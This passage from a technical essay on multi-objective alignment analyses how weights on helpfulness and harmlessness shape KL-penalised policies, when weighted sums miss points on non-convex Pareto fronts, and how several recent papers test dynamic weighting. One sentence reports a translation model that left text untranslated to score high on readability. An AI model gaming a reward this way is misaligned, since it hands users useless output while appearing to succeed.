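where the variance is that of harmlessness under the current policy. At λ = 1 in the example, the variance is about 18.9, so the rate is about 3.8. Raising λ by 0.1 should then add about 0.38 to expected harmlessness, which agrees with an exact calculation at λ = 1.1.

The variance changes with the policy, as the example shows at β = 5:

| λ | Probability of A, B, C | E[r] | E[g] | dE[g]/dλ |
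|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.21, 0.09 | 7.80 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.25, 0.37 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 | 1.62 | 8.08 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.93 | 0.40 | 9.49 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.87 | 0.17 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds almost 3 points of harmlessness, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds less than 0.4. By λ = 3, the policy nearly always refuses, so its responses vary too little for a higher weight to have much effect.

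With many prompts, the rate is the average of the variances within each prompt, divided by β, so differences between prompts do not affect it. Huang and colleagues derive this formula in their analysis of how to choose λ for a threshold. If a model almost always refuses dangerous requests and almost always gives the same answer to each ordinary one, its harmlessness scores may vary widely across prompts, yet changing λ may hardly affect them.

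The same derivation for helpfulness gives dE[r]/dλ = Cov(r, g)/β, which is about −3.7 at λ = 1. Raw helpfulness rose in the example with the insult because the covariance was positive there. Penalised helpfulness can't rise as λ increases, because its rate of change is −λVar(g)/β. Along the penalised front, each extra point of harmlessness lowers penalised helpfulness by λ points, so the weight is still an exchange rate between the two.

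*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves a related rule for training at a fixed weight. In a small KL-penalised step from the current policy, each score changes approximately in proportion to its covariance with the weighted sum, so a score with a negative covariance falls even as the sum improves. In the paper's experiment on IFEval, an instruction-following test, helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the weighted sum and did not improve, while compliance with the instructions' constraints had a far larger covariance and improved.

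### Choosing weights that spread policies evenly

A developer who wants a range of policies might train at evenly spaced weights. Since the policy changes quickly at some weights and slowly at others, the results are likely to bunch together in some places and leave wide gaps elsewhere. *SURF* (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front; Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyses this unevenness and proposes a way to correct it.

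They put weights w and 1−w on two rewards, keep β fixed and subtract the penalty from both. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the front is then for the pair (E[r] − βKL, E[g] − βKL). With a single prompt, the speed at which the score pair moves along this front as w changes is

v(w) = √(w² + (1−w)²) × Var(r − g)/β.

The square root varies only between about 0.71 and 1, so most of the unevenness comes from the variance of the difference between the two scores.

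In the example with the uniform reference model and β = 5, the speed is 10.0 at w = 0.5 and 8.6 at either end, so evenly spaced weights would work fairly well. At β = 1, the speed is 59.7 at w = 0.5 and 0.26 at either end. As w goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the gap E[r] − E[g] goes from −6.8 to 6.8, which is about two thirds of its entire range, and the other four fifths of the possible weights cover the remaining third.

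Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled along the front. Dividing by the front's total length gives Φ(w), the fraction of the front covered by that point. To get N equal segments, the developer chooses the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For a single prompt with known scores, the developer can calculate Φ directly. For a language model, SURF estimates it during training:

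1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a policy briefly at each.
2. Measure the straight-line distances between neighbouring policies' score pairs, and use their running total to estimate Φ.
3. Move part of the way from the old estimate of Φ to the new one, which keeps noisy measurements from causing sudden jumps.
4. Choose new weights from the updated estimate, continue training each policy from where it stopped, and repeat.

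Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in Φ shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N², provided the training at each weight is accurate enough. The proof relies on a reformulation in which the objectives are strongly convex. Such a reformulation exists for KL-penalised problems when optimising over all policies, but not in general when optimising over a network's parameters, so the language-model results are an empirical test of the method.

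For that test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summary and another its faithfulness to the facts. They set β to 0.05 and compared six evenly spaced weights with six chosen by SURF, which kept the two extreme weights and adjusted the four in between. After the same initial training at w = 0.5, every policy received 12 further passes.

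| | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of gaps, divided by their mean | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Longest gap divided by shortest | 5.89 | 2.93 |
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 3.76 | 4.03 |

Scoring the same policies without the KL term gave almost the same improvements in spacing. The evidence for more even spacing is fairly good, but the gap ratio for SURF had a standard deviation of 5.35, larger than its mean. Hypervolume is the area that the policies' score pairs dominate, measured from a fixed poor reference point. The difference in hypervolume was also smaller than the standard deviation of either result. These standard deviations come from ten batches of 64 prompts, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

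Jiang and colleagues also tried averaging the trained parameters of the two extreme policies, which takes much less compute than training a policy at each weight. The longest gap was then 161 times the shortest, and the hypervolume was only 0.75.

### A weight needs its β and its score scales

The policy depends on the scores only through (r + λg)/β, so doubling both r and g has the same effect as halving β. In the example at λ = 1 and β = 5, doubling every score reduces B's probability from 25 to 18 per cent, although the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness is unchanged. To keep the same policy, the developer must also double β, which *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes for a single reward.

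The two common ways of writing the weights, with λ or with w = 1/(1+λ), also stop being interchangeable. Switching from λ to w divides the scores by 1 + λ, so keeping β the same makes the penalty 1 + λ times as strong relative to the scores. With β = 5, the policy in the example refuses 98 per cent of the time at λ = 4 but only 57 per cent at w = 0.2. To recover the first policy with w, the developer would have to reduce β to 1.

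When the weights add up to one, the formula for the best policy can be used to avoid training a model for every weight. Suppose a developer trains one model on helpfulness alone and another on harmlessness alone, with the same reference model and β. Raising their response probabilities to the powers w and 1−w, multiplying them and rescaling gives exactly the best policy for weight w. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) develops a method that combines models this way one token at a time as they generate text. This only approximates combining the probabilities of whole responses.

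Rearranging the formula shows that, for a fixed prompt, β log[π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] equals the weighted score plus a constant. Comparing a fully optimised policy with its reference model therefore gives the ranking of responses by weighted score. As *MATO* (2026) points out, this recovers only the combined score, so a method that needs the individual scores must get them another way. Finding the size of the differences in the combined score also requires knowing β.

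Equally weighted rewards can have very unequal influence on training when their spreads differ. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies this in GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to a prompt and rates each by how its total reward compares with the others'. For two equally weighted, independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the rating that guides training, so the second reward dominates.

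They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model left the text in English and scored 0.99 for readability. When they divided each reward by its standard deviation among the sampled responses before adding them, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66.

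Dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it also makes the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness vary from prompt to prompt. If all the sampled responses to a harmless question are almost equally safe, the division magnifies tiny differences in harmlessness until they count as much as large differences in helpfulness. Training therefore no longer maximises one fixed weighted sum of the original scores. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead compute a separate improved policy for each score, then train one policy to imitate them all in proportion to the weights. The scales of the scores don't matter if each separate policy has its own penalty coefficient, adjusted to reach a chosen divergence, but the developer must choose those divergences.

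## Non-convex fronts and the policies no weight selects

Suppose the developer requires the model to give the same response every time it sees the same prompt, which rules out coin flips. In the example, the partial answer B, which scores 4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, is then Pareto-optimal again, but training on a fixed weighted sum will still never select it.

### The arithmetic for the partial answer

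With weight w on helpfulness and 1−w on harmlessness, the full answer A at (10, 0) scores 10w, the refusal C at (0, 10) scores 10(1−w), and B scores 4 at every weight. B does at least as well as A only if w ≤ 0.4, and at least as well as C only if w ≥ 0.6, so no weight satisfies both conditions. B comes closest at w = 0.5, where it is one point behind the other two.

If B improves to (6, 6), its weighted sum is 6 at every weight, so it beats A when w is below 0.6 and C when w is above 0.4. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, or equivalently any λ between 2/3 and 1.5, therefore selects it. If B scored (5.1, 5.1), only weights between 0.49 and 0.51 would select it, and at (5, 5) it would at best tie with A and C, at w = 0.5. A developer who tries a handful of weights and never gets B therefore can't tell whether no weight selects B or the weights were too far apart.

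A point is supported if some weighted sum selects it. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a system for exploring trade-offs in conversation, notes that supported points lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every attainable pair. Not every point on the boundary is supported, though. The hull of A, B and C is a triangle with B at one corner, but no weighted sum selects B because that corner faces down and to the left, towards low scores.

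With a finite number of responses, a Pareto-optimal response is unsupported exactly when some random mixture of the others dominates it. The even mixture of A and C scores (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4) but not (6, 6).

### A sliding line skips a dent

For a given weight, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line, and the best policy is the last point the line touches as it slides towards higher scores. With B at (4, 4), that point is A if helpfulness has slightly more weight and C if harmlessness does. Moving λ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore raises harmlessness from 0 to 10 and lowers helpfulness from 10 to 0, and no weight in between selects B.

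Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain the failure by relating the weight to the slope of the front. On a smooth front that bulges outwards, each slope occurs at one point, and the line with that slope touches the front there. On a dented stretch, the front rises above the line on both sides of the point where their slopes match, so that point has a lower weighted sum than nearby points on the front. If the desired policy lies in the dent, a developer who used the exact exchange rate there as the weight would be training away from that policy.

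The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that if the whole front curves inward, weighted sums can find only its two ends. It therefore considers weighted sums problematic when the front's shape isn't known in advance.

Whether a weight can select a policy depends on the whole attainable set, because a point can beat its neighbours and still lie in a dent in the front. Suppose the possible responses score (10, 0), (5, 2), (4, 4), (2, 5) and (0, 10). The point (4, 4) lies beyond the line between its two neighbours, so a developer who compared only those three would find a bulge. At equal weights, (4, 4) beats both neighbours by half a point but loses to the two extremes by a full point.

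### A continuous example

Three separate responses may make the failure look like the result of having too few options. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous range of options. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. One can think of x as a dial on a model, with cos x as the helpfulness lost and sin x as the harm done. At x = 0 the model does no harm and loses all its helpfulness, and at x = π/2 the reverse is true. Since both quantities are losses, the quarter circle that the dial traces is a non-convex front.

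In the constrained problem, cos x falls as x rises, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows, x\* = arcsin ε. The Lagrange multiplier is the weight λ\* at which the slope of cos x + λ\* sin x is zero at x\*. This slope is −sin x\* + λ\* cos x\*, so λ\* = ε/√(1−ε²). With a limit of ε = 0.6, x\* is about 0.644, the helpfulness lost is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75.

Now drop the limit and minimise cos x + c sin x for some fixed coefficient c. The second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative everywhere below π/2, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one of its ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimiser is therefore π/2, which does the maximum harm and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimiser is 0, which gives up all helpfulness. At c = 1 the ends tie. For a limit of 0.6, the totals are:

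| Coefficient c | Total at x = 0 | Total at the wanted point | Total at x = π/2 | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 | both ends |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.5 | 0 |

Setting c to the multiplier, 0.75, makes the desired point the worst choice on the whole dial. The multiplier only makes the slope zero at that point, and the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

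### Why gradient descent moves away from the wanted point

Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so it may not reach the end with the lower total. At c = 0.75, any start below 0.644 leads to x = 0 and any start above it leads to π/2. A run that starts at 0.5 ends at x = 0 with a total of 1, although the total at π/2 is 0.75. The dividing point is at arctan c, so changing c moves it, but gradient descent doesn't settle there for any c. For a run that starts at 0.5, the result switches from one end to the other when c passes about 0.55, rather than at c = 1.

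A run that started exactly at the wanted point would stay there, because the slope is zero, but small errors grow. With a step size of 0.02, each step increases the distance from the wanted point by about 2.5 per cent, so an error of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in fewer than 190 steps. Ramirez and colleagues do reach the wanted point, but they use a damped multiplier that changes during training.

They adapted the example from blog posts by two machine learning researchers. In the first, *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), Degrave and Korshunova ran 200 steps of gradient descent on the sum of two losses, with a weight α on the second. With one model, adjusting α moved the result smoothly along the front. They then changed how the model's parameters affect the losses, but kept the losses and the training method the same. The results now fell into two clusters, one ignoring the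 first loss and the other ignoring the second, and no value of α gave a useful balance.

They explain this with a pebble on a sloping plane. The plane's height is the total loss, its two horizontal directions are the separate losses, and the Pareto front is an edge that the pebble cannot cross. Changing α tilts the plane. If the front bulges towards the corner where both losses are low, the pebble rests against the bulge, and a small tilt moves it slightly along the front. If the front is dented, the pebble slides along it to one end. The desired point in the dent is a saddle, because the total loss rises as the pebble moves back from the front but falls as it moves along the front in either direction.

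In these runs, tuning α changed how many starting points led to each corner but never produced a third outcome. Degrave and Korshunova add that real fronts probably combine bulges and dents. A slight change in α can then make the result jump from one bulge to another, even from the same starting point. Developers who plot only the total loss may conclude that α is sensitive and needs more tuning. The post demonstrates a mechanism on a toy problem and doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

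The partial answer B is unstable in the same way when a language model learns by sampling its own responses. Whatever λ is, at least one of A and C has a higher weighted score than B. Suppose λ is 1 and the model gives B 98 per cent of the time and A and C 1 per cent each. B's weighted score is 8, and the average is 8.04. Reinforcement learning makes responses that score below the average less likely, so the model starts to give B less often. If the model gave B every time, it would keep doing so, because training would never sample an alternative.

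### A non-convex loss surface does not imply a non-convex front

A neural network's total loss is non-convex as a function of its parameters, but this does not imply that the Pareto front has dents. Ramirez and colleagues encourage that inference when they show that fixed weights are justified for convex problems and add that deep learning problems are rarely convex. Without convexity, the front is no longer guaranteed to be free of dents, but it may still have none.

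Consider a model with a single parameter θ that gives the full answer A with probability σ(θ) and the refusal C otherwise. Its expected helpfulness is 10σ(θ) and its expected harmlessness is 10(1−σ(θ)). Both are S-shaped functions of θ, neither convex nor concave. Yet every score pair the model can reach lies on the straight line between A and C, so the front is still convex.

Convex losses can also produce a non-convex front if the constraint is non-convex. Suppose two losses x and y must be non-negative, and only pairs with x² + y² ≥ 1 are allowed. Both losses are linear, but the constraint excludes the region where both are low, which leaves the same dented quarter circle as in the cosine example. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) includes a test problem of this kind. The paper attributes the failure of weighted sums on all but one of its test problems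 to non-convex functions or constraints. That explanation does not hold in general, because the model with the single parameter θ has non-convex functions and a straight front.

Dey and Xu (2026), in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*, make the same distinction for constrained problems. The theory needs convexity only in the set of objective and constraint values that the permitted choices produce, although many textbooks require the set of choices itself to be convex. Dey and Xu cite a result that for any two quadratic functions without linear or constant terms, the pairs of values they produce form a convex set, even if the functions are non-convex.

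We therefore have to look at the scores a language model can attain to find out whether its front has a dent. A dent has three plausible sources: a requirement that the model respond deterministically, a network that can represent only some policies, and a score that is not an average.

### Deterministic responses and many prompts

For a single prompt, restricting the choice to deterministic policies is enough to produce the dent at B. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), developers who allow random mixtures can build the whole front from the deterministic policies that weighted sums find. If they rule out mixtures and want to cover any preference that increases with both scores, they need every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, including the unsupported ones.

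Developers usually train by sampling, so the policy is stochastic during training. The restriction appears if they later switch the randomness off. Suppose a policy gave A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent, for an expected harmlessness of 4. If it now always gives its most likely response, that response is A, and its harmlessness drops to 0.

A real model, however, sees more than one prompt. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, each with the same three responses and scores. A deterministic policy may respond to them differently:

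| Responses to the two prompts | Average scores |
|---|---|
| A and A | (10, 0) |
| A and B | (7, 2) |
| A and C | (5, 5) |
| B and B | (4, 4) |
| B and C | (2, 7) |
| C and C | (0, 10) |

Answering one prompt and refusing the other scores (5, 5), the same as the coin flip, but without randomness. Always giving B is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal. The front still has dents at (7, 2) and (2, 7), but they are shallower. At λ = 1, these points have a weighted sum of 9, compared with 8 for always giving B and 10 for the best policies.

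With k such prompts, a Pareto-optimal policy gives B at most once, because replacing two Bs with one A and one C improves both averages. If it gives B once, its weighted sum at λ = 1 is 10 − 2/k. This falls short of 10 by 0.02 with 100 prompts and by 0.0002 with 10,000.

The Shapley–Folkman theorem extends this to prompts with different responses and scores. Each prompt has a set of possible score pairs, and a deterministic policy picks one pair from each set and averages them. Any average that a stochastic policy can reach can also be reached by a policy that randomises on at most two prompts, because there are two scores, and responds deterministically to the rest. With many prompts, those two hardly affect the average, so making them deterministic too changes the scores very little.

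Dey and Xu state that if k sets in n dimensions each fit inside a ball of radius γ, every point in the convex hull of their average lies within √n × γ/k of a point in the average. In the example, n is 2 and the three responses fit inside a circle of radius 7.07 around (5, 5), so the bound is 10/k. For 10,000 prompts, that is 0.001. The true distance here is smaller, about 3.7/k.

*An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) recounts that Shapley and Folkman worked out the theorem in private communications and that Starr published it in 1969. Starr was studying markets where buyers have non-convex preferences that largely average out when there are many buyers. In 1976 Aubin and Ekeland applied the theorem to optimisation problems made up of many separate terms.

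When prompts differ in frequency, the bound depends on the most common one. If that prompt's share of traffic is p, the bound in the example is 10p. A single request that made up a fifth of all traffic could therefore leave a noticeable dent in the front, though very common prompts are more likely to be greetings than requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

The dent disappears completely in the limit. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that if no single situation has a positive probability of occurring, either at the start or later on, then for every policy, including every random one, some deterministic policy has exactly the same expected scores. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) describes a similar result for prediction. The set of attainable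 average losses is convex, even if the losses are not, provided that no single input has positive probability and the class of predictors is *decomposable*. A class is decomposable if following one of its predictors on some inputs and another on the rest gives a predictor that is also in the class. Answering some prompts and refusing others is a combination of this kind.

This is little help to a developer who wanted B. Weights miss hardly any attainable score pairs, but they can still miss a particular response. If 10,000 prompts all resemble the original one, a policy with average scores of (5, 5) answers half of them in full and refuses the other half, so no user gets a safe partial answer. If the prompts are different wordings of one request, someone who gets a refusal can try another wording, much as they could repeat a request to a model that chooses at random whether to answer.

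### Networks that can represent only some policies

Stochastic policies can also have a non-convex front if the network cannot produce the mixtures that would make it convex. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which controls its caution, and gives A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), 8 and e^θ. At θ = 0 it gives B 80 per cent of the time and A and C 10 per cent each, which scores (4.2, 4.2). Raising θ to 2 changes the scores to about (2.1, 6.8), and raising it further approaches constant refusal.

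Each setting of the dial is Pareto-optimal among the policies the model can represent, because more caution always lowers helpfulness and raises harmlessness. Yet no weight selects any of these settings. For λ below 1, the weighted sum keeps growing as the dial moves towards A, and for λ above 1, it keeps growing towards C. At λ = 1, it is lowest at θ = 0 and rises in both directions. The front has a dent because the model cannot mix A and C without also giving B. Determinism is not the cause, since the model samples its responses at random.

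A large network has far more freedom than a policy with one adjustable parameter. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that, for a rich enough class of functions, the Lagrangian form of a constrained problem has the same optimal value as the original, even if the losses are non-convex. It then bounds the extra error from using a parametrised class that is not itself convex. This error depends on how rich the parametrisation is.

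A similar estimate limits the depth of a dent in the front. Suppose that for any mixture of two of its policies, the network can produce a policy whose probability for any set of responses is within one percentage point of the mixture's. If scores run from 0 to 10, that policy's expected scores are within 0.1 of the mixture's. The front therefore falls short of the straight line between any two of its points by at most 0.1 on either score.

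Degrave and Korshunova argue that anyone who relies on tuning weights needs a proof that the front is convex for the specific model in use, and that such a proof is hopeless for a neural network. This is fair if the developer needs an exact guarantee, but in practice it would be enough to know that any non-convex regions are shallow. For trained language models, only measuring the front can show that.

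### Worst cases and quantiles

The convexity results of Qiu et al. and Lu et al. concern expected scores. The expected score of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of the policies' expected scores, but other measures of harm do not average this way.

Suppose the developer measures harmlessness by the worst response the model ever gives. Alone, the responses still score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), but the even mixture of A and C now scores (5, 0) because its worst response is A, the full answer. Any mixture that includes A has a worst case of 0 and is no more helpful than A alone. Any mixture of B and C has a worst case of 4 and is less helpful than B alone. A, B and C are therefore the only Pareto-optimal policies. By the same arithmetic as before, no weight selects B, even though a developer could sensibly want it.

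The result is similar if the harmlessness score is a quantile, such as the level that at least 90 per cent of responses reach. The policy can then give A up to 10 per cent of the time without lowering that score. Three policies are Pareto-optimal. The first always gives A and scores (10, 0). The second gives B 90 per cent of the time and A otherwise, and scores (4.6, 4). The third gives C 90 per cent of the time and A otherwise, and scores (1, 10). The second has a higher weighted score than the first only if λ is above 1.35, and a higher one than the third only if λ is below 0.6, so no weight selects it.

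More prompts do not help if the developer takes the worst case or the quantile over all responses together. One full answer among 10,000 prompts still makes the worst case 0. But if the developer takes the worst response to each prompt and then averages over prompts, the many-prompts argument works again. For example, if a policy answers one of two prompts and refuses the other, the worst cases are 0 and 10, which average to 5.

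A developer can sometimes avoid the dent in the front by measuring how often harm occurs. Suppose a response scores 1 on harmlessness if its old score was at least 4, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the share of acceptable responses. The full answer A scores (10, 0), the partial answer B scores (4, 1) and the refusal C scores (0, 1). B now dominates C, and for any λ above 6 it is the unique maximiser of the weighted sum, even when randomised policies are allowed.

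## Whether trained language models have non-convex fronts

Many alignment papers assume that the fronts of trained language models are non-convex. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, state that a fixed weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". That is true, but it matters only if a trained model's front is non-convex.

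They expect this because sampling responses from a parametrised policy makes the scores non-convex functions of the parameters. But a model with non-convex scores can still have a straight front, as the one-parameter model that mixed the full answer A and the refusal C did. Sampling is in fact a reason to expect no dent, because random mixtures make the attainable set of all stochastic policies convex.

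### What would count as evidence

Suppose a developer tries a fine grid of weights and gets only policy A at (10, 0) or policy C at (0, 10). A new method then produces a third policy.

If the new policy scores (4, 4), like the partial answer B, it lies in a dent in the front. Choosing at random between the two fixed-weight models would still do better, averaging (5, 5).

If the new policy scores (6, 6), it also beats the random choice, but it is not in a dent. Its weighted sum at λ = 1 is 12, against 10 for A and C, so fixed-weight training at λ = 1 should have found it but did not reach the maximum weighted sum.

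The same reasoning applies whenever a new method beats a fixed-weight model on both scores, because the new policy also has a higher weighted sum at the weight the developer used for the old one. Such a result is evidence that the old model's training was incomplete, although papers often present it as a sign that weighted sums cannot reach parts of the front.

To show that fixed weights miss a useful policy, a paper would need to find one that beats every model trained with finely tuned fixed weights and every random choice between two of those models (or up to three, if there are three scores). The comparison must use equal compute and equal KL divergence from the reference model, since a policy that moves further from that model can improve both raw scores. Even a policy that passed this test would point to a training problem. To show that the front has a non-convex part, a paper would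 need a gap between fixed-weight results that persists on finer grids and across random seeds, and an undominated policy inside the gap that lies below the straight line joining the results on either side.

### Dynamic weights on mathematics problems

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 maths problems. Each response scored 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity (showing explicit steps). They tried three fixed weight vectors on these scores: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), equal weights and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). These cover few of the possible trade-offs among three scores. They also built each "front" from the undominated checkpoints of a training set-up and averaged those checkpoints' test scores, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

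Their hypervolume-guided method leaves the weights alone. It multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the front. The exchange rates between the scores therefore never change. Under standard GRPO, even the factor drops out, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. The GRPO comparison thus amounts to training the same way twice, and the differences give a rough measure of noise:

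| Weights | Fixed: accuracy, tokens, clarity | With the factor: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.832, 701, 0.962 | 0.850, 619, 0.970 |
| Equal | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.825, 683, 0.955 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.840, 731, 0.967 |

The pairs differ by up to 0.018 in accuracy, 82 tokens in length and 0.020 in clarity.

Their gradient-based method does change the weights. At each step it computes a separate gradient for each score and raises the weight of scores whose gradients are large or agree with the others. Lu, Wang and colleagues prove that if the step sizes have a finite sum, no weight can grow without bound relative to the others, and the weights converge. In their run, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. None of the three baselines trains from the start with the final weights,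 which would have tested whether changing the weights during training mattered.

With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached an accuracy of 0.836 and a clarity of 0.980 with 650 tokens. The accuracy-focused baseline matched its accuracy but used 831 tokens. These runs all used a decaying learning rate. In the earlier experiment, which used a constant rate, the efficiency-focused fixed weights had already reached an accuracy of 0.837 and a clarity of 0.970 with 650 tokens. The gradient-based method's only advantage over that run is 0.010 in clarity, which is within the noise.

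Unfinished training is the most likely explanation for the weaker baselines. The efficiency-focused weights gave 842 tokens under the decaying learning rate and 650 under the constant one. With REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm, the accuracy-focused weights gave 1,375 tokens under the decaying rate and 837 under the constant one, while the dynamic method gave 1,202. The 837 comes from the fastest-converging of three repeated runs. The dynamic method may well train faster, since under GRPO it reached its front after 63 steps on average, compared with 72 for the fixed weights.

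On Qwen3-8B, the three scores largely improved together. On Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortening responses lowered accuracy, and the methods of Lu, Wang and colleagues brought only limited gains. A dent in the front can matter only where scores conflict, so if dents explained the methods' advantage, that advantage should have appeared on these two models.

### Gradient methods for helpfulness and harmlessness

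Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work directly with helpfulness and harmlessness in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Their method, GAPO, builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). At each step, MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients of all the scores. A small step along this average improves every score unless the average is zero, in which case the policy is *Pareto stationary* and training stops. Before averaging, GAPO divides each gradient by its length or squared length so that a score with a small gradient does not dominate the direction.

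These methods can stop inside a dent that fixed-weight training would leave, but perhaps only because they started there. In the earlier model with a single caution parameter θ, raising θ always lowers helpfulness and raises harmlessness. The two gradients therefore point in opposite directions at every θ, so MGDA never moves. It would return the policy at θ = 0, which mostly gives the partial answer B, only if training began there.

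P-GAPO, a variant that lets users state preferences, has the reverse problem. It scales both gradients to length one and adds them with fixed weights. On the front the two gradients point in opposite directions, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 leave a net push of 0.2 towards the preferred score. The policy keeps moving in that direction until one gradient vanishes or the developer ends the run.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are some of the results:

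| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |

The main comparison includes the two extreme weights but no fixed weight between them, so it cannot show that a tuned weighted sum would do worse. Its results are also evidence against a dent in the front. Choosing at random between the two single-score models, with the odds set to match GAPO's helpfulness of 7.48, would give an average harmlessness of −8.7, far below GAPO's 7.92. In the comparison, the version that divides by length has the highest weighted sum for any λ between 0.17 and 2.86, and the version that divides by squared length has the highest for λ between 0.10 and 0.17. Every undominated model is therefore supported, as is also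 the case on a second set of prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A fully trained run at λ = 1 should do at least as well as GAPO on that sum. The comparison doesn't report KL divergences, so part of GAPO's lead over other methods could also come from moving further from the reference model.

Calculating a separate gradient for every score takes a lot of compute in a large model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with PAMA, which balances the scores' *advantages*, or how far a response's score exceeds the expected score. The paper proves that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. But a fixed-weight run that has converged is also Pareto stationary, because the weighted sum of its gradients is zero.

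He and Maghsudi paired response length with sentiment on GPT-2, with humour on GPT-2 XL and with harmlessness on LLaMA-2 7B. In each experiment they compared PAMA's training curves with those of one fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA. On the sentiment task, PAMA ended well above the fixed-weight baseline on both scores over eight trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. PAMA's policy would therefore have a higher weighted sum at any positive weights, including the baseline's, which means the baseline had not maximised its own objective.

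PAMA's advantage also failed to carry over to MATH-500. When Lu, Wang and colleagues reimplemented it, accuracy was 0.36 and responses averaged 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. Lu and Jiang also found that PAMA failed to learn the task. Both MATH-500 studies rewarded short responses, whereas all three of He and Maghsudi's experiments rewarded long ones.

### A comparison of ten methods

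Lu and Jiang compared their own method, COVER, with nine existing methods, using nine models and six datasets. COVER raises a score's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. They looked for *interference*, in which one score falls well below its peak while another improves. On MATH-500, it occurred in 19 of 30 REINFORCE runs, 18 of them on two Qwen2.5 models. The choice of model thus mattered more than whether the weights were fixed or adaptive.

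On a third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only equal fixed weights showed interference, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak. When GRPO replaced REINFORCE, the fixed weights showed no interference and ended level with COVER at 0.62. Changing the training algorithm does not change which scores the network can attain, so a dent in the front cannot fully explain the interference. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

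The most direct test of fixed weights used IFEval, the instruction-following test, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness here is a word count that reaches its maximum at 150 words. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Weights on helpfulness, constraints, conciseness | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
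| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

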